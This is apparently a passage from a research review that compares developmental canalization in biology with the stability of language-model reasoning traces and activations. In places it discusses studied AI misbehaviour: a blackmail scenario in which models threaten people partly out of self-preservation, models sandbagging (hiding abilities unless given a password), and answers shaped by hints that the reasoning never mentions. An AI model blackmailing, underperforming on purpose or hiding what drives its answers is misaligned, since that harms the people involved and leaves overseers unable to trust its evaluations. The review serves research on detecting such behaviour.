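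The measured importance of planning sentences may also be too high, because of how the measure selects traces. If a model decided at random, just before answering, whether to blackmail, and mentioned the threat only when it was about to make it, an earlier sentence about the plan would have no influence. But the traces that never mention the plan again would be exactly those without blackmail, so comparing them with the rest would make the early sentence look decisive. Self-preservation sentences are less affected by this problem, because a model can easily make a threat without writing about its survival. The finding that self-preservation matters little is therefore more secure than the finding that planning matters.

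### What happens when a model restates its progress

A model's training can affect how readily its traces follow a changed record. In *The Dichotomy Between Pattern Recognition and Step-by-Step Reasoning*, Nadgir, Balasubramanian and Chaudhari (2026) trained versions of a small model to solve equations. One version wrote out the current equation after every operation, others did so less often, and one listed only the operations. The version that always wrote out the equation was right 97.3 percent of the time, compared with 58.7 percent for the version that never did, which was only slightly above the 56.4 percent for a version trained to answer without any reasoning.

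The researchers then replaced some of the models' operations with random ones. The replacements didn't change the solution, but the model had to take them into account. For example, the model that restated every equation had reached −4(2x + 13) = −132 when the researchers made it add 5 to both sides. It wrote the new equation, then subtracted 5, which returned the trace to exactly the equation it had left, even though the inserted step stayed in the text. It went on to the correct answer, x = 10.

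Recovery was usually less successful. With a 20 percent chance of a random operation at each step, the version that always restated the equation correctly answered about 88 problems with at least one replacement, compared with about 309 for the version that never restated it. When the first version made an error in an equation, it tended to carry the error forward. When the researchers inserted an equation from a different problem, it tended to solve that one instead, like the invented model R, which copies whatever is in the record.

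The other version was more robust because its answers depended little on its reasoning. Even without disturbances, 16.6 percent of its correct answers followed incorrect steps, and with disturbances the share reached 35 percent. In the version that always restated the equation, the share never exceeded 3 percent. A reader can trust that version's steps more, but a bad edit also harms its accuracy more. Nadgir and colleagues recommend restating the equation at moderate intervals as a compromise.

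Nadgir and colleagues also found that much larger models can work from little of their own text. Qwen3-14B kept about three quarters of its accuracy on competition mathematics problems when it could see only the question and the last 400 tokens. Its correct traces on these problems are usually about ten times that long. Under that restriction, a model can't look back to a decision it made 2,000 tokens earlier. Unless the recent text reflects that decision, a disturbed trace could return only to a course that the question itself makes likely. They tested only questions with correct answers, so it's unknown whether the same holds for choices such as the advisor's.

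### Matched traces that chose differently

A disturbed trace may return to the choice it was already heading for, or the model may favour one answer whichever way the trace was heading. Telling these apart requires a prompt that leads to both outcomes. Macar and colleagues used several, including the blackmail setting, a similar one about whistleblowing, and eight prompts that ask Qwen3-8B whether to interview a job applicant. Across those eight, the model said yes 46 percent of the time on average. But in the blackmail tests they disturbed only traces that were heading for blackmail, and in the hiring study they measured the effects of the model's own sentences without inserting any from outside. Neither experiment compares how traces heading for opposite choices respond to equal disturbances.

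The two-way test with the advisor would supply that comparison. A few sentences after a sharp turn towards the structured note or the municipal bond, each trace would receive a sentence in favour of the other product. The result could then be a single number:

loyalty = P(note | chose the note, pushed towards the bond) − P(note | chose the bond, pushed towards the note).

Suppose that, without any push, 95 percent of continuations from the first group and 5 percent from the second end with the note. Different mechanisms would then give results like these:

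| What the disturbed traces do | Chose the note | Chose the bond | Loyalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Return to their own choice | 90% | 10% | +80 points |
| Go where the prompt pulls them | 70% | 70% | 0 points |
| Stay where the push left them | 15% | 85% | −70 points |

The prompt is the same in both groups, so its incentives can't explain a positive score. If answers forced immediately after the push show that the push worked, something in the trace must explain the score. Those answers should contain only a product name, because the egg problem shows how much a model can work out again while writing its final answer.

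The experiment should use both on-policy and off-policy pushes at several strengths and leave at least ten sentences for recovery. If the traces do return, a follow-up experiment could delete the sentences that still support the original choice, such as a description of the client that suits only one product, and test whether the traces still return to it. A return that depends on such a description would still be canalization, with the description playing the role that *Krüppel* and *knirps* play in the fly.

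None of these studies of edited text makes this comparison. Akarlar comes closest, comparing true and false completions of the same short prompts, but disturbed the activations rather than the text. Disturbing a single step turned a true completion false in 87.5 percent of cases, while false completions tended to stay false. If the advisor behaved like that, a disturbance would change one of its choices but not the other. A single loyalty score would hide this difference, so the two groups need separate results as well.

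## Are there attractors in the model's internal states?

Activations are lists of numbers, so researchers can change them by any amount in any direction. This gives them finer control than inserting a sentence, which stays in the text and can't be made half as strong or reversed. They have mostly changed activations within one forward pass, the computation that takes the model from the text so far to its next token.

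### Flat regions with sharp borders

Each layer of the network adds its results to a running vector for each token, called the residual stream. Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, explored the space between two such vectors. They used pairs of prompts that differ only in the last word, such as "The house at the end of the street was very" and the same words ending in "in". If A and B are the vectors for the last word after the first layer, they replaced A with

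A + α(B − A)

for 50 values of α from 0 to 1, ran the remaining layers, and measured how far the final vector had moved.

A network that responded evenly would give a straight line. In Qwen2-0.5B, a small model from Alibaba, the final vector hardly moved at first, then jumped, then hardly moved again. The model's preference between "quiet" and "a", its most likely next words for the two prompts, switched in a similar way. Janiak and colleagues call the flat stretches stable regions. For prompts ending in "a cloud of mist" and "a cloud of dust", the line was nearly straight, which they take to mean that both prompts are in the same region.

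They repeated the test with 1,000 pairs of unrelated ten-token prompts and models of up to 7 billion parameters. Untrained networks gave nearly straight lines, and the jump became sharper with more training and in larger models. Networks therefore learn these regions during training. Several other model families gave similar results, but Google's Gemma did not.

A small change to an activation inside a stable region barely changes the model's output, much as small changes in *Fgf8* near its normal level barely change a mouse's face. The output's low sensitivity to the activation in that region is enough to explain this, even if nothing moves the activation back toward its original value.

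The same caution applies to an informal experiment on GPT-2, a small OpenAI model from 2019. After "The temperature was 98.", the model assigns a probability of 0.88 to a digit coming next, because it treats the period as a decimal point. Pushing the activation towards the sentence-ending reading with strength 20 barely changed that probability, but strength 30 cut it to 0.001. Turning sentence endings into decimal points took about four times as much force as the reverse, which the experimenter interpreted as a sign that the sentence-ending basin is deeper. This evidence is weak because it comes from only four prompts in each direction. The force needed to change a prediction also measures only how far the activation is from the border between the two readings along one line, not whether the activation would return after a smaller push.

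### Error correction that favours some directions

One theory predicts that networks have such flat regions. A language model seems to represent more concepts than its activations have dimensions, so concepts have to share dimensions, and each active concept interferes slightly with many others. To compute reliably, the network must suppress this interference without suppressing real signals. It should therefore resist a push in an arbitrary direction more than a push along a concept's direction.

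Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, tested this prediction. To find a direction for gender, they averaged the differences between activations for paired sentences such as "He ran home" and "She ran home". They then rotated an activation a towards a direction d without changing its length:

a(α) = cos(α) a + sin(α) ‖a‖ u,

where α is the angle of rotation and u is a vector of length 1 that points along the part of d at right angles to a. They made the change at the second layer and measured its effect at the second-to-last. The plateau-breaking angle is the smallest rotation for which the effect passes a threshold. For each pair of directions, they set the threshold at half the peak effect of the weaker one.

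Mixtures of two directions provide the actual test. If the network responds only to the total size of a push, an even mixture of gender and wealth should break the plateau as easily as either one alone. If each concept has a threshold of its own, the mixture has to go further, because only part of it points along each concept. An exponent p places the network between these extremes:

(s₁ / sin α₁)ᵖ + (s₂ / sin α₂)ᵖ = 1.

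Here α₁ and α₂ are the angles at which each direction alone breaks the plateau, and s₁ and s₂ are the amounts of each direction in a mixture that just breaks it. If p is 2, only total size matters, while a very large p means the thresholds are independent.

| Type of direction in Gemma-2-9B | Mean p | Median p |
|---|---|---|
| Concepts from paired sentences | 2.42 | 2.30 |
| Features found by a sparse autoencoder, a network that splits activations into candidate concepts | 2.28 | 2.19 |
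| Directions optimized to have a large effect | 2.21 | 2.16 |
| Average differences between random texts | 2.05 | 2.02 |
| Random directions | 2.03 | 2.02 |

The concept directions also gave values of p above 2 in five other models, each from a different developer. When Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim gradually turned the concept directions into random ones, p fell steadily to 2.

The preference is consistent but slight. Suppose two concepts each break the plateau at 30 degrees. If p is 2.3, an even mixture of them breaks it at about 31.5 degrees, whereas if the thresholds were fully independent, the mixture would break it at 45 degrees. The true preference may be stronger, because the measured directions only approximate the concepts the model uses. In a small artificial network whose concepts the researchers knew exactly, p was 3 to 3.4, and moderate errors in the directions lowered it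 to between 2.3 and 2.6.

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim mention broad basins of attraction as one possible explanation for the plateaus, along with error correction and a mechanism that maps unfamiliar activations back to familiar ones, but they don't claim to have found attractors. Their main model belongs to the family that Janiak and colleagues called an exception, so whether a plateau appears may depend on the model version or on how the researchers push the activations.

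Random noise is too weak a test for a reasoning trace. Rotations towards gender or wealth had larger effects than equal rotations in random directions. An advisor's trace could withstand random noise but still change under a push of the same size towards the client's fear of losses.

Neither study tested a decision in progress. Janiak and colleagues' large test used ten-token prompts, and Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim used five-token snippets of web text. A corresponding test for the advisor would measure the plateau-breaking angle along the direction that separates the note from the bond, just before and just after a sharp turn towards one of them. If the turn leads into a basin, the angle should be larger afterwards.

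### Does the disturbance itself fade?

When a disturbance leaves the output unchanged, the later layers may have removed it or simply not responded to it. *Detecting the Disturbance* (2025) tracked an injected vector through the later layers to tell these cases apart. The disturbed residual stream gradually turned to nearly the same direction as the undisturbed one, and the part of their difference along the injected vector decayed exponentially. The paper concludes that the network actively weakens disturbances.

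This is the closest thing to a return within a forward pass, but both measurements can improve even if the stream doesn't return. Suppose the stream has length 10 and the disturbance adds 5 at right angles. The cosine similarity between the disturbed and undisturbed streams, which is 1 when they point the same way, is then 0.89. If later layers lengthen the stream to 50 and leave the disturbance at 5, the similarity rises to 0.995 although the disturbance hasn't shrunk. The disturbance may also leave its original direction by turning into another. The length of the whole difference between the streams would show whether the disturbance had faded.

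Jaca and colleagues measured that length in a reasoning model with 1.5 billion parameters. A small disturbance to one token grew quickly in the first few layers, stayed about the same size through the middle of the network, and shrank in the last layers, which they interpret as the network settling on its next token. In their analysis, the growth comes from attention and from the feed-forward blocks, which process each token separately, while normalization, which rescales the vectors, counteracts it.

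*Hallucination Basins* (2026) applies the word "basin" to this path through the layers. It places the centre of each basin at the average activation for nearly empty prompts, such as "The" or "Hello". A state that enters the basin stays there through the remaining layers and leads to the same output regardless of context. That would describe context ceasing to affect the output while the model computes one token, which is very different from a decision that holds for thirty sentences.

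A disturbance that has faded by the final layer may still influence a token fifty places later. When the model computes a later token, its attention mechanism uses what the middle layers computed for earlier tokens, and the disturbance may still be present there. Stability within one forward pass therefore doesn't guarantee stability across the reasoning trace.

### What can recur when the text keeps growing?

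A language model's state is all the text so far and the activations computed from it. Since the text only grows, no state can recur, so strictly speaking a trace can't have a fixed point.

Jaca and colleagues deal with this by treating a context window of limited length as the state. The state grows until the window is full, and then each new token replaces the oldest one. For most of their measurements, they follow only the newest token's activation, which isn't a complete state. Two traces could pass through nearly the same activation and then diverge because their earlier text differs, whereas in an ordinary dynamical system without noise, two paths that meet can't separate again.

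Their experiment did show a kind of error correction between tokens. When two runs differed by a tiny change to the numbers representing the prompt, they typically chose the same tokens for a while, and the distance between their activations sometimes shrank. Then, at some step, they chose different tokens, and their activations quickly moved apart. About 10 percent of pairs did not follow this pattern.

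Choosing a token works like rounding. If a difference between two runs is too small to change the choice, both receive exactly the same new token as input. But rounding preserves a wrong token as well as a right one. If the advisor writes "note" where it would otherwise have written "bond", every later step receives "note". The invented model R, which copies its latest record and never corrects it, behaves this way. With ordinary random sampling, which Jaca and colleagues switched off, two runs can diverge even if nobody disturbs either one.

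Exact recurrence is possible if each output replaces the previous text. Jaca and colleagues cite work by Wang and colleagues in which a model repeatedly paraphrased its own output and settled into repeating cycles. In such a loop, "attractor" has its usual meaning. *Perturbation Dose Responses in Recursive LLM Loops* (2026) compares loops that replace the text with loops that append to it or continue it as a dialogue, and tests how firmly a run stays in its basin by making controlled changes to the text. It distinguishes switching basins from escaping permanently, as any test of return must. A reasoning trace is an appending loop, so results from replacement loops don't automatically apply to it.

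Long conversations are appending loops too, and some seem to drift towards the same themes. The best-known case is the "spiritual bliss" state of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, in which conversations turn to spiritual subjects. A basin would make conversations with different beginnings end similarly, but the same thing would happen if each reply agreed with the previous message and went slightly further. A better test would be to change the subject midway and see whether the conversation drifts back.

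An informal forum post, *Mapping LLM attractor states*, looked for more such states in DeepSeek v3. Its author fed the model 1,000 long conversations, asked at the end of each which part felt "most alive", and found that the answers formed five clusters. A commenter objected that this unusual question may have created the clusters. The topics certainly influenced them, since about a fifth of the conversations were close to pornographic and one cluster was sensual. The post is weak evidence of attractors because its author didn't test whether the model returns to a cluster after a disturbance.

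### Swapping activations between true and false answers

Akarlar looked for basins during generation by swapping activations between two runs of the same prompt, one that had ended in a true statement and one that had ended in a false one. At a chosen layer and token, Akarlar replaced one run's activation with the other's and let the model continue. At the most effective layers, this turned 87.5 percent of true completions false, but only 33.3 percent of false completions true. The averages over all 28 layers were 68.5 and 16.0 percent. Akarlar concludes that false completions sit in a basin that is easy to enter and hard to leave.

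This conclusion needs a control that puts an activation from one true run into another true run, but Akarlar's control swaps all started from false runs. When Akarlar reran the prompts without a swap, only 10.4 percent of completions were correct, so a swap that merely disrupted a true run might often produce a false answer.

The headline figures are also the highest from 28 layers, each tested with only 24 trials. Two further sets of trials repeated the most damaging swap at the same layer and token, and in one of them it turned 58.3 percent of true completions false, instead of 87.5 percent. The opposite swap there succeeded in 20.8, 29.2 and 12.5 percent of trials on three occasions. Akarlar reports that swapping four tokens in a row raised the success rate from 12.5 to 33.3 percent, and takes this as a sign of a deep basin. But 12.5 percent is the lowest of the three results, so much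 of the rise could be noise.

In a preliminary test that looks more like a return to an attractor, Akarlar removed a direction associated with false answers from the model's activations, and the model rebuilt it within two or three steps. But the prompt and the text were still in the model's context, so it may have computed the direction again from them, as it can recompute the answer to a mathematics problem.

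### Fitted regimes

In *A Statistical Physics of Language Model Reasoning*, Carson and Reisizadeh (2025) fitted equations to the paths that activations take, without disturbing them. They recorded the final layer's activation at the end of each sentence in about 9,800 traces from eight models. To keep the calculation manageable, they used only the 40 directions along which the activations vary most, which account for about half of the total variance.

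A single linear equation that predicts each sentence's activation from the previous one explained about 51 percent of the variance. Its errors formed clusters, so Carson and Reisizadeh fitted four equations instead and let the trace switch among them at random. They call these four modes regimes and suggest that the regimes correspond to phases such as breaking a problem down or putting an answer together. The new model explained about 68 percent of the variance on traces not used for fitting.

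Whether a regime is an attractor depends on the numbers in its equation. A version with one dimension shows why:

next x = x + mx + b + noise.

If x changes by mx + b with each sentence, then with m = −0.2 and b = 1, x tends towards 5, and a displacement from 5 shrinks by 20 percent per sentence. With m = 0.1 and b = −0.5, x stays at 5 if it starts exactly there, but a displacement grows by 10 percent per sentence. Either equation could describe a fitted regime and predict x at the next sentence well. A regime can also last a long time because switches are rare, even if nothing pulls the trace back after a displacement.

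Carson and Reisizadeh clustered the errors in predicting each move from one sentence to the next, so their clusters show different kinds of move rather than places that the trace returns to. They take the clusters as evidence of several basins, but a person who alternates between short and long steps also has two clusters of steps and may never visit the same place twice.

The fitted regimes also depend on the model. Equations fitted to Llama-2-70B on school mathematics explained 73 percent of the variance in that model's other mathematics traces and 65 percent on a different task. The same equations explained only 48 percent of the variance in Mistral-7B's traces on the same mathematics problems.

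Their most suggestive result comes from traces containing misleading prompts about subjects such as public health. After each step, they asked the model whether the false claim was true. Its answers tended to stay near full rejection or move sharply towards full acceptance. In the fitted equations, a trace that had entered the accepting regime was pulled strongly towards complete acceptance. This resembles a valley, but it is a property of the fitted equations, and the misleading text was still in the context and could produce the same pull. The fruit-fly attractors also came from a fitted model, but experiments in real embryos confirmed that removing two repressor genes made the border more variable. The equivalent test in a language model would be to push a trace out of the accepting regime and see whether it goes back.

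Clusters in a model's activations can easily be mistaken for attractor basins. Akarlar found five clusters of prompts in activations read before the first generated token and linked them to different basins, but the activations seem mainly to distinguish types of question. Across all prompts, they predicted how often each prompt would lead to a false answer, with a correlation of 0.78. The correlation was close to zero among prompts about invented people and things, and slightly negative among prompts with a false premise.

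### Networks designed to settle

Some newer networks do have attractors in the strict sense, because their designers built them to repeat one computation until the result stops changing. Huang, Geng and Kolter (2026), in *Equilibrium Reasoners*, trained such networks on Sudoku puzzles and mazes. The network keeps a state z of fixed size and updates it with the same rule each time:

z_next = f(z; puzzle).

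At a fixed point, the update leaves z unchanged. The distance between f(z) and z, called the residual, therefore measures how close the network is to settling.

Because the state has a fixed size, Huang and colleagues could start the same puzzle from many random states and watch where each run ended. They used 512 random starts across 256 Sudoku puzzles and describe four kinds of landscape:

| Landscape | Result of different starts | What improves accuracy |
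|---|---|---|
| No correct attractor | Every run ends in a wrong answer | Neither more updates nor more starts |
| Correct and false attractors | The start determines which answer the run reaches | More starts |
| Correct attractor with a narrow basin | Few runs reach the correct answer | More starts, and sometimes more updates |
| Broad correct attractor | Most runs reach the correct answer | More updates |

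The landscape with both correct and false attractors corresponds to the two-valley system. The one with a broad correct attractor is closer to dx/dt = 1 − x, where every start leads to the same place. Recovery to a correct answer in ordinary reasoning traces couldn't distinguish these two cases, but the random starts used here can.

A run can also settle firmly on a wrong answer. If every update shrinks distances within a basin to at most a fraction L of what they were, then

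distance to the attractor ≤ residual / (1 − L).

With L = 0.9 and a residual of 0.01, the state is within 0.1 of an attractor, but that attractor may encode a wrong solution. When the network was trained from one fixed starting state, choosing the run that had settled most completely could be less accurate than taking a majority vote. Choosing that run became reliable after Huang and colleagues trained the network with random starts and added noise to its updates. That training also raised accuracy on mazes from 44.9 to 82.2 percent. With four times as many updates and 128 starts per puzzle, accuracy reached 93.0 percent on mazes and 99.8 percent on Sudoku.

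*Solve the Loop* (Fein-Ashley and Rashidinejad, 2026) applied the idea to language models. In its design, an ordinary network makes a first guess at the vector from which the model predicts the next token. A second network then refines that vector repeatedly until it hardly changes. In a small test version, the refinement converged for 99.7 percent of tokens, after 8.4 rounds on average. When it began from zero instead of the first guess, only 71.3 percent converged within the allowed number of rounds.

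The second network must receive the first guess in every round. When it received the guess only as a starting point, 12.4 percent of tokens converged, and the fixed point could become independent of the input. An attractor is useful here only if it depends on the question. Otherwise, it would resemble the states in *Hallucination Basins*, where the output is the same whatever the context.

### Why ordinary models are different

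These results don't carry over to ordinary language models, which pass each token through their layers once. Since each layer has its own weights, there is no single update to repeat and no residual to measure. The model does apply the same rule for every token, but between applications it chooses a token at random and adds it to the text. Even Fein-Ashley and Rashidinejad's model settles only while it computes one token. Once it adds that token to the text, it has a new fixed point to find. Its attractors could help it choose the next word of the advisor's reasoning without making the recommendation stable.

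They also found that during training, the first guess moved so close to the fixed point that removing the refinement hardly affected performance, which they call equilibrium internalization. Perhaps ordinary models also learn to produce in one pass what a repeated process would settle on. That wouldn't make the result an attractor, because an attractor also has to draw nearby states toward it. A table, for example, can list 5 as the answer to a sum without any process that would correct 4.9 to 5.

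Researchers could run the advisor's two-way test inside the model. They would rotate the activations of a few tokens towards the opposite choice, rather than insert a sentence, and then use a probe after each new sentence to track which product the activations point towards. Rotating the activations by the same amount in directions unrelated to the choice would show how much effect any disturbance of that size has.

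Unlike an inserted sentence, such a push leaves the existing text unchanged, so researchers can discard the disturbed activations at any point and recompute them from the text. If the trace then returns to its original choice but would have kept the new one without recomputation, the effect of the push was stored in the activations. If it keeps the new choice after recomputation, the words written since the push are enough to sustain it.

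## Do reasoning models carry hidden variation, and does robustness help or hinder change?

Biologists disturb organisms to see whether development returns to its course and to expose differences that normal development hides. For example, two flies with different genes can look alike but respond differently to the same disturbance. If reasoning traces are canalized, they might also hide differences. Canalization might also make a model harder to change by further training, though some work on evolution suggests it could make change easier.

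### Differences that normal development hides

A gene variant can matter in one environment and have no effect in another. *Cryptic Genetic Variation in Evolutionary Developmental Genetics* (Paaby and Gibson, 2016) calls this conditional neutrality. Natural selection can't remove a variant while it has no effect, so many such variants can build up in a population as cryptic variation. Paaby and Gibson describe a study of nematode worms in which 59 percent of 308 genetic influences on the activity of distant genes depended on temperature.

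The classic case of hidden variation involves Hsp90, a chaperone, or protein that helps other proteins fold correctly. In 1998, Rutherford and Lindquist impaired Hsp90 in fruit flies, and new body forms appeared. They proposed that Hsp90 normally masks genetic differences the flies already carry, and that stress can expose these differences to selection by impairing Hsp90. Biologists call a gene with this role a capacitor, because it stores variation and releases it later. If breeders keep selecting a form that appeared in this way, it can eventually develop even when the capacitor works normally, much as in Waddington's experiments with ether.

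Researchers later saw similar effects in plants and fish, but *Chaperones, Canalization, and Evolution of Animal Forms* (Sato, 2018) also reviews reasons for doubt. Several studies of particular traits in flies found no convincing evidence that Hsp90 was involved. Reducing Hsp90 also activates transposons, stretches of DNA that can insert themselves elsewhere in the genome and cause new mutations. Some of the unusual flies may therefore have carried new mutations rather than old ones. Another hypothesis explains canalization without capacitors, attributing it to many genes that each slightly modify the effects of others.

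According to Paaby and Gibson, loss of a gene called HTZ1 hid the effects of new mutations about as often as it revealed them. Removing a gene can therefore reveal hidden differences even if that gene was never a buffer. They conclude that there is ample circumstantial evidence of buffering, but that the role of buffering in adaptation is not yet established.

### How robustness can help evolution find new forms

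An organism is robust to mutation if most mutations leave its form unchanged. It is evolvable if mutations can give it new forms for selection to act on. Andreas Wagner argued in 2008 that the apparent conflict between the two disappears once we distinguish a genotype from the form it produces. Partha and Raman (2014), in *Revisiting Robustness and Evolvability*, explain this argument and test it again with simulated RNA, a chain molecule that folds into different structures.

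Many RNA sequences fold into the same structure. Greenbury, Schaper and colleagues (2016), in *Genetic Correlations Greatly Increase Mutational Robustness*, count about 16.8 million possible sequences of 12 units but only 57 folded structures, though 85 percent of the sequences don't fold. Sequences that share a structure and are connected by single mutations form a neutral network. A population can drift through this network while the folded structure stays the same.

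To illustrate the effect of the drift with an invented example, suppose an organism has three genes, each either 0 or 1, and a mutation flips one of them. The genotypes 000, 001, 011 and 111 all produce form A. The other four each produce a different form: 010 gives B, 100 gives C, 101 gives D and 110 gives E.

| Genotype with form A | Mutations that keep form A | New forms one mutation away | Form after flipping the first gene |
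|---|---|---|---|
| 000 | 1 of 3 | B, C | C |
| 001 | 2 of 3 | D | D |
| 011 | 2 of 3 | B | A |
| 111 | 1 of 3 | D, E | A |

The more robust genotypes, 001 and 011, can reach fewer new forms with one mutation, so robustness does limit change for a single individual. But a population can drift from 000 to 111 one mutation at a time and keep form A throughout. Along the way, it comes within one mutation of all four other forms. Form B, by contrast, has only one genotype, and every mutation turns it into A or E.

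The last column shows cryptic variation. Four individuals, one with each genotype, look identical until they all get the same mutation. Two then keep form A, one changes to form C, and the other changes to form D.

Partha and Raman found the same contrast in RNA. Among a million sequences, robustness and evolvability had a rank correlation of about −0.75. Among 25,000 structures, the correlation was +0.68 if all mutations were equally likely and +0.49 with realistic mutation rates. The positive correlation comes partly from their method, because they multiplied each structure's evolvability by how common the structure is, and common structures tend to be more robust. They also simulated populations of 100 sequences that could mutate only without changing their structure. Populations with a common structure came within one mutation of more new structures, as the argument predicts, but the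 correlation across 1,000 structures was weak.

### When robustness does reduce change

Drifting helps only if it brings different forms within reach. Greenbury and colleagues found that neighbours on a neutral network tend to be surrounded by similar forms, which slows the discovery of new ones. In the three-gene example, suppose that 010, 100, 101 and 110 all produced form B. Form A would be as robust as before, but a population would find only B, however long it drifted.

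The source of the robustness may matter too. *Degeneracy* (Whitacre, 2010) contrasts identical backup parts with parts whose functions only partly overlap. For example, cells can break down glucose by two chemical pathways that can replace each other but have different side effects. In simulations, systems with identical backups were robust but could reach few new forms. Systems with partly overlapping parts were both robust and evolvable, even though the total set of functions was the same. Whitacre proposes that evolvability may require this partial overlap, but the evidence comes from abstract models.

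### What would count as hidden variation in a model?

For a reasoning model, real cryptic variation would mean that traces, or whole models, behave alike in ordinary use but diverge under the same disturbance. To test for this in the financial advisor example, we could take ten prefixes from the same prompt that differ in wording but all have a 95 percent probability of ending with the structured note. We would then add the same reminder that the client fears losses to each prefix and resample.

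If the probability falls to about 50 percent in all ten prefixes, the recommendation is fragile, but the prefixes contained no hidden differences that this reminder could bring out. If it stays at 90 percent in five prefixes and falls to 10 percent in the other five, the prefixes did contain such differences. The average is 50 percent in both cases, so researchers would have to report the result for each prefix separately. With 50 continuations per prefix, a gap of 80 points is very unlikely to be due to chance.

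The doubts about Hsp90 suggest a further check, because a disturbance can create differences as well as reveal them. If the differences come from the edited prefixes, resampling each prefix should give percentages similar to the first set. To compare whole models, researchers would need to give every model the same new prompt or the same further training, because adding different random noise to each would make even identical models diverge.

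### Hints that a trace never mentions

Macar and colleagues studied hints that influence a model's answer but leave no obvious sign in its trace. They gave R1-Distill Qwen-14B multiple-choice questions with and without a hint that favoured a wrong answer, such as a remark that a professor thinks the answer is B. They kept 40 questions where the hint raised the frequency of the hinted answer by at least 10 percentage points over 100 runs. For each question, they picked one trace that gave the hinted answer without mentioning the hint.

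They then copied the beginning of this trace into a prompt with the same question but no hint, and had the model continue it 100 times. They repeated this with the copied text ending after each sentence of the trace in turn. The longer the copied text, the more often the model gave the hinted answer, and the increase was usually gradual rather than concentrated in one sentence. The hint also made the word "Wait", a sign of doubt, 30 percent less frequent.

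Macar and colleagues call this nudged reasoning. They think the model really does reason its way to an answer, but the hint biases many small choices, such as which fact to recall or whether to backtrack. They point out that more than 80 percent of the time such hints don't change the answer, which would be surprising if the model simply adopted the hint and justified it afterwards.

Some increase was bound to appear, because the researchers selected traces that ended with the hinted answer. This selection doesn't explain why the increase is gradual, but it makes it unclear how much of the increase the hint caused. Researchers could measure the hint's contribution by copying text from all the hinted traces, whatever their answers. Without a hint, the average outcome probability doesn't drift, so any average rise would come from the hint's effect on the text.

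This is a weak counterpart of cryptic variation. A cryptic difference has no effect until something disturbs the system. The hint is hidden from someone who reads the trace, but it already visibly changes how often the model gives a certain answer. The bias also persists simply because the biased sentences are still in the text.

Hints that fail to change the answer would make a better test. One could match traces containing such hints with traces written without a hint, and insert the same expression of doubt into both. If the hinted traces then switched to the hinted answer more often, the hint would have left a difference that didn't show in the answer until the doubt was inserted.

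### Wrong answers that traces have in common

The intermediate answers in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* might also look like hidden alternatives. Pairs of traces of the same problem had a median overlap of 0.71, where overlap is the number of answers the traces share divided by the number that appear in at least one of them. For example, if one trace passes through 12, 18 and 24 and another through 12 and 18, their overlap is 2/3.

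This measures similarity between traces, so it can't show that they differ in hidden ways, but it may indicate where a disturbed trace is likely to go. If each problem has its own small set of tempting wrong answers, a disturbance should lead to one of them more often than to some other wrong answer. The biological parallel would be disturbed embryos that always develop the same few abnormalities.

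Some intermediate answers, however, are partial results rather than real alternatives. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* reports that gemma-4-26B gave 21 as a forced answer while calculating 21 + 56 − 7 = 70. Two traces that use the same method will share such partial results, so a test of the prediction would first have to separate them from alternative final answers.

### What random noise in the weights brings out

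The closest parallel to the Hsp90 experiment is a study of sandbagging, or deliberately scoring below one's ability on a test. In *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models*, Tice, Kreer and colleagues (2024) added noise, in the form of random numbers, to models' weights at 100 different strengths. Some of the models were instructed to answer wrongly, and others were trained to hide an ability unless the prompt contained a password. The best score with noise was at most 1.15 times the score without it for models working normally, and about 1.2 to 10 times for models that were sandbagging.

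The ratio exaggerates the contrast, since a model that starts at 80 percent can't exceed a ratio of 1.25, while one that starts at 10 percent can reach 10. On multiple-choice questions, a model that tries to answer wrongly can also score below chance, so noise could raise its score just by making its answers random. But random answers are rarely correct in school mathematics, and noise made one password-locked model's score there five times as high on average, so it probably did disrupt whatever was hiding the ability.

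Even so, this isn't like the accumulated variation that biologists attribute to flies, because the researchers hid a known ability on purpose. They also compared each model with itself at full strength, when it behaves very differently. A test of cryptic variation would compare a password-locked model with a weaker model that gets the same score and see whether noise makes them behave differently.

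Tice and colleagues assumed that noise would almost never substantially improve a model that was already showing its full ability. Gan and Isola (2026), in *Neural Thickets*, found many exceptions. They created up to 5,000 noisy copies of a model, kept the 50 that did best on a small set of examples, and combined their answers by vote. This often worked as well as standard training for a task. Among Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, larger models had a greater share of noisy copies that outperformed the original. Most copies got better at one task and worse at others. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) had already found the noise test for sandbagging unreliable and unable to distinguish deliberate underperformance from an ordinary failure to bring out a model's ability.

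Part of the gain was superficial. On school mathematics problems, 19.0 percentage points of one small model's improvement came from putting answers in the required format, and 12.3 points came from solving problems it had previously got wrong. These experiments concern evolvability rather than cryptic variation, because they start from a single set of weights and so have no existing differences to reveal. Each noisy copy is a new mutant, and the experiments measure how many useful mutants lie nearby.

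Dufour, Gardès and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations*, reproduced the gains without changing the model's weights. They added random numbers to the scores from which the model calculates the probability of each token. Each variant had its own fixed set of numbers, which made it favour some tokens and avoid others in every answer. On a set of competition mathematics problems, selecting and combining 1,000 such variants raised the accuracy of OLMo-3-7B from 63.3 to 81.3 percent, while the same number of copies with noisy weights reached 74.7 percent. In a larger comparison with equal budgets, the two methods did not differ significantly on 22 of 28 combinations of model and task.

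Much of the benefit comes from voting. If three independent voters are each right 70 percent of the time, their majority is right 78.4 percent of the time, even though no voter has improved. When Dufour and colleagues sampled answers from the unchanged OLMo model and took a majority vote, accuracy on the same mathematics problems was 77.7 percent. Ordinary sampling could therefore already reveal the ability. The starting score of 63.3 percent was low because the model always took the most probable token and gave a single answer. Weaker models did need the selection step, and Dufour and colleagues don't rule out that useful variants exist near a model's weights.

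In *On Potentiality and Actuality of Foundation Models*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) scored noisy copies one at a time, so voting can't explain their related results. In their main experiment, they trained one vector per layer and added it to the activations for every input. Across 18 models and 17 tasks, this raised average accuracy from 62.0 to 74.6 percent, matching a common training method that changes the weights. Because the vectors are the same for every question, they conclude that the model already had the ability and the vectors only switched it on.

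That conclusion needs qualifying, because a constant vector could also teach models an arbitrary lookup table, which can't have been present beforehand. Gröger and colleagues therefore count an ability as already present only if the vector also works on inputs outside its training data.

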